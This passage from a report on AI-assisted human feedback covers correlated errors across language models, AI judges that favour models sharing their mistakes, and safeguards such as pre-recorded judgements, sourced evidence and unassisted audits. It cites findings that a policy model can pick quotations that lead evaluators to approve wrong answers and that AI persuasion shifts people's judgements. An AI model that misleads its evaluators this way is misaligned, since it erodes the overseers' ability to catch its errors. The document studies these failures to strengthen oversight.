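Using a different company's model doesn't remove the problem. On the first leaderboard, sharing a company added only about 2 points to the agreement rate. Accuracy mattered much more. The researchers' regression predicts that two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average would agree on about 74% of their shared errors. On the second leaderboard, sharing a company added 7 points and sharing an architecture added another 8, more than the same increase in accuracy. So changing model family probably helps, though how much varies a lot. In one extreme case, models from Google and the company Writer gave the same answer on nearly every question that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

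An older result shows that adding more models also has limits. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reports that all 37 models it tested were wrong on 160 of more than 12,000 questions. On seven of those, at least 36 models chose the same wrong answer. A few of the seven could be mistakes in the answer key, but a panel of these models would have approved the wrong answer to the rest almost unanimously.

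These shared errors affect how AI systems judge each other. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had nine AI judges mark answers from 39 models without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. For example, one large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate (51% against 41% on multiple-choice versions of the questions). The researchers also found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models improved, which is a problem for a schedule that relies on AI assistance mostly in later rounds.

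Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, offer a possible way to choose a less similar assistant. They collected ordinary answers from 38 recent models and measured how much better two models' answers compress together than separately:

distance = (size of both together − smaller size) / larger size

If two answers compress to 400 bytes each and 600 bytes together, the distance between them is 0.5. Answers that share more patterns have a lower distance. The researchers then removed the part of the distance that came only from how often each character appeared.

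Tieman and Markou compared this measure with how often models failed together on ten benchmarks, after correcting for chance. The least similar pairs of models still failed together more than chance would predict, but the excess was about half that of the most similar pairs (0.086 compared with 0.167). The excess was almost the same however much the answers differed in meaning (0.141 and 0.139). The overall relationship between similarity and shared failure was weak, and Tieman and Markou didn't test whether choosing dissimilar models produces a better group of judges.

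### Using another model family

These measurements give some support for using an assistant from another model family, but a developer should choose an assistant by how many errors it makes. The best test would use mistakes that experts have found in the current policy model's answers. If one candidate misses 60% of them and another misses 35%, the second is the better choice whoever made it, provided it doesn't raise many more false alarms. Kim and colleagues similarly recommend calibrating each pairing of judge and model against known answers.

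The test needs repeating after each round, as the example with assistants A and B shows. It also covers only errors that experts can find. None of the benchmark studies measured how well models critique specialist answers.

### Recording a judgement before showing help

If experts recorded a judgement before seeing the assistant's help, the assistant couldn't influence that judgement, but it might still lead them to change it for the worse. Participants in Hackenburg's experiments recorded their opinions before talking to the AI, and it still shifted those opinions. In the debate trial by Carro and colleagues, people also chose an answer before seeing any AI help. Neither study had a comparison group that skipped the first judgement, so we can't tell whether recording it made people more resistant to the AI's influence. Recording a judgement first could also make experts defend a wrong answer.

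The better reason to do it is that a developer can measure how often experts switch from right to wrong on answers with planted flaws, and can keep both judgements. Collecting both judgements for every comparison would cancel the time saved. With the times in the earlier cost example, doing so for a random 10% of comparisons would raise the average from 40 minutes to at most 52, which seems acceptable.

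### Showing evidence instead of verdicts

The direct evidence for withholding verdicts comes from the fact-checking trial by Jain and colleagues, where the benefit disappeared once raters had practice. Other findings support Nakano and colleagues' worry about letting the policy model choose the evidence. Evaluators in Wen's study had the full passage but still accepted quotations that the policy model had picked to support a wrong answer, and participants in Hackenburg's study barely noticed inaccurate claims.

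Evidence should therefore come from a separate system and include a link to the original, so that the expert can read the surrounding text. This only works if the expert has time to follow the links. If experts have three minutes per answer, giving them evidence is not much safer than giving them a verdict.

### Keeping an unassisted audit

A standing audit can reveal errors that spread because everyone trusted the assistant, but not errors that experts also miss without it. Wen and colleagues similarly point out that developers who check a few examples by hand can be fooled by the same answers that fool raters.

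The reading task had reliable answers because several people judged each question without a time limit. An audit could likewise have two or three experts judge each answer without a time limit, ideally people who never work with the assistant. Suppose 5% of approved answers contain a certain kind of error. If auditors always recognise it, checking 60 answers gives a 95% chance of finding at least one. They need to check about 120 if they recognise it half the time, and no sample is large enough if they never recognise it.

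For errors that no auditor would recognise, developers would have to rely on tests against real outcomes, as Leike proposed.
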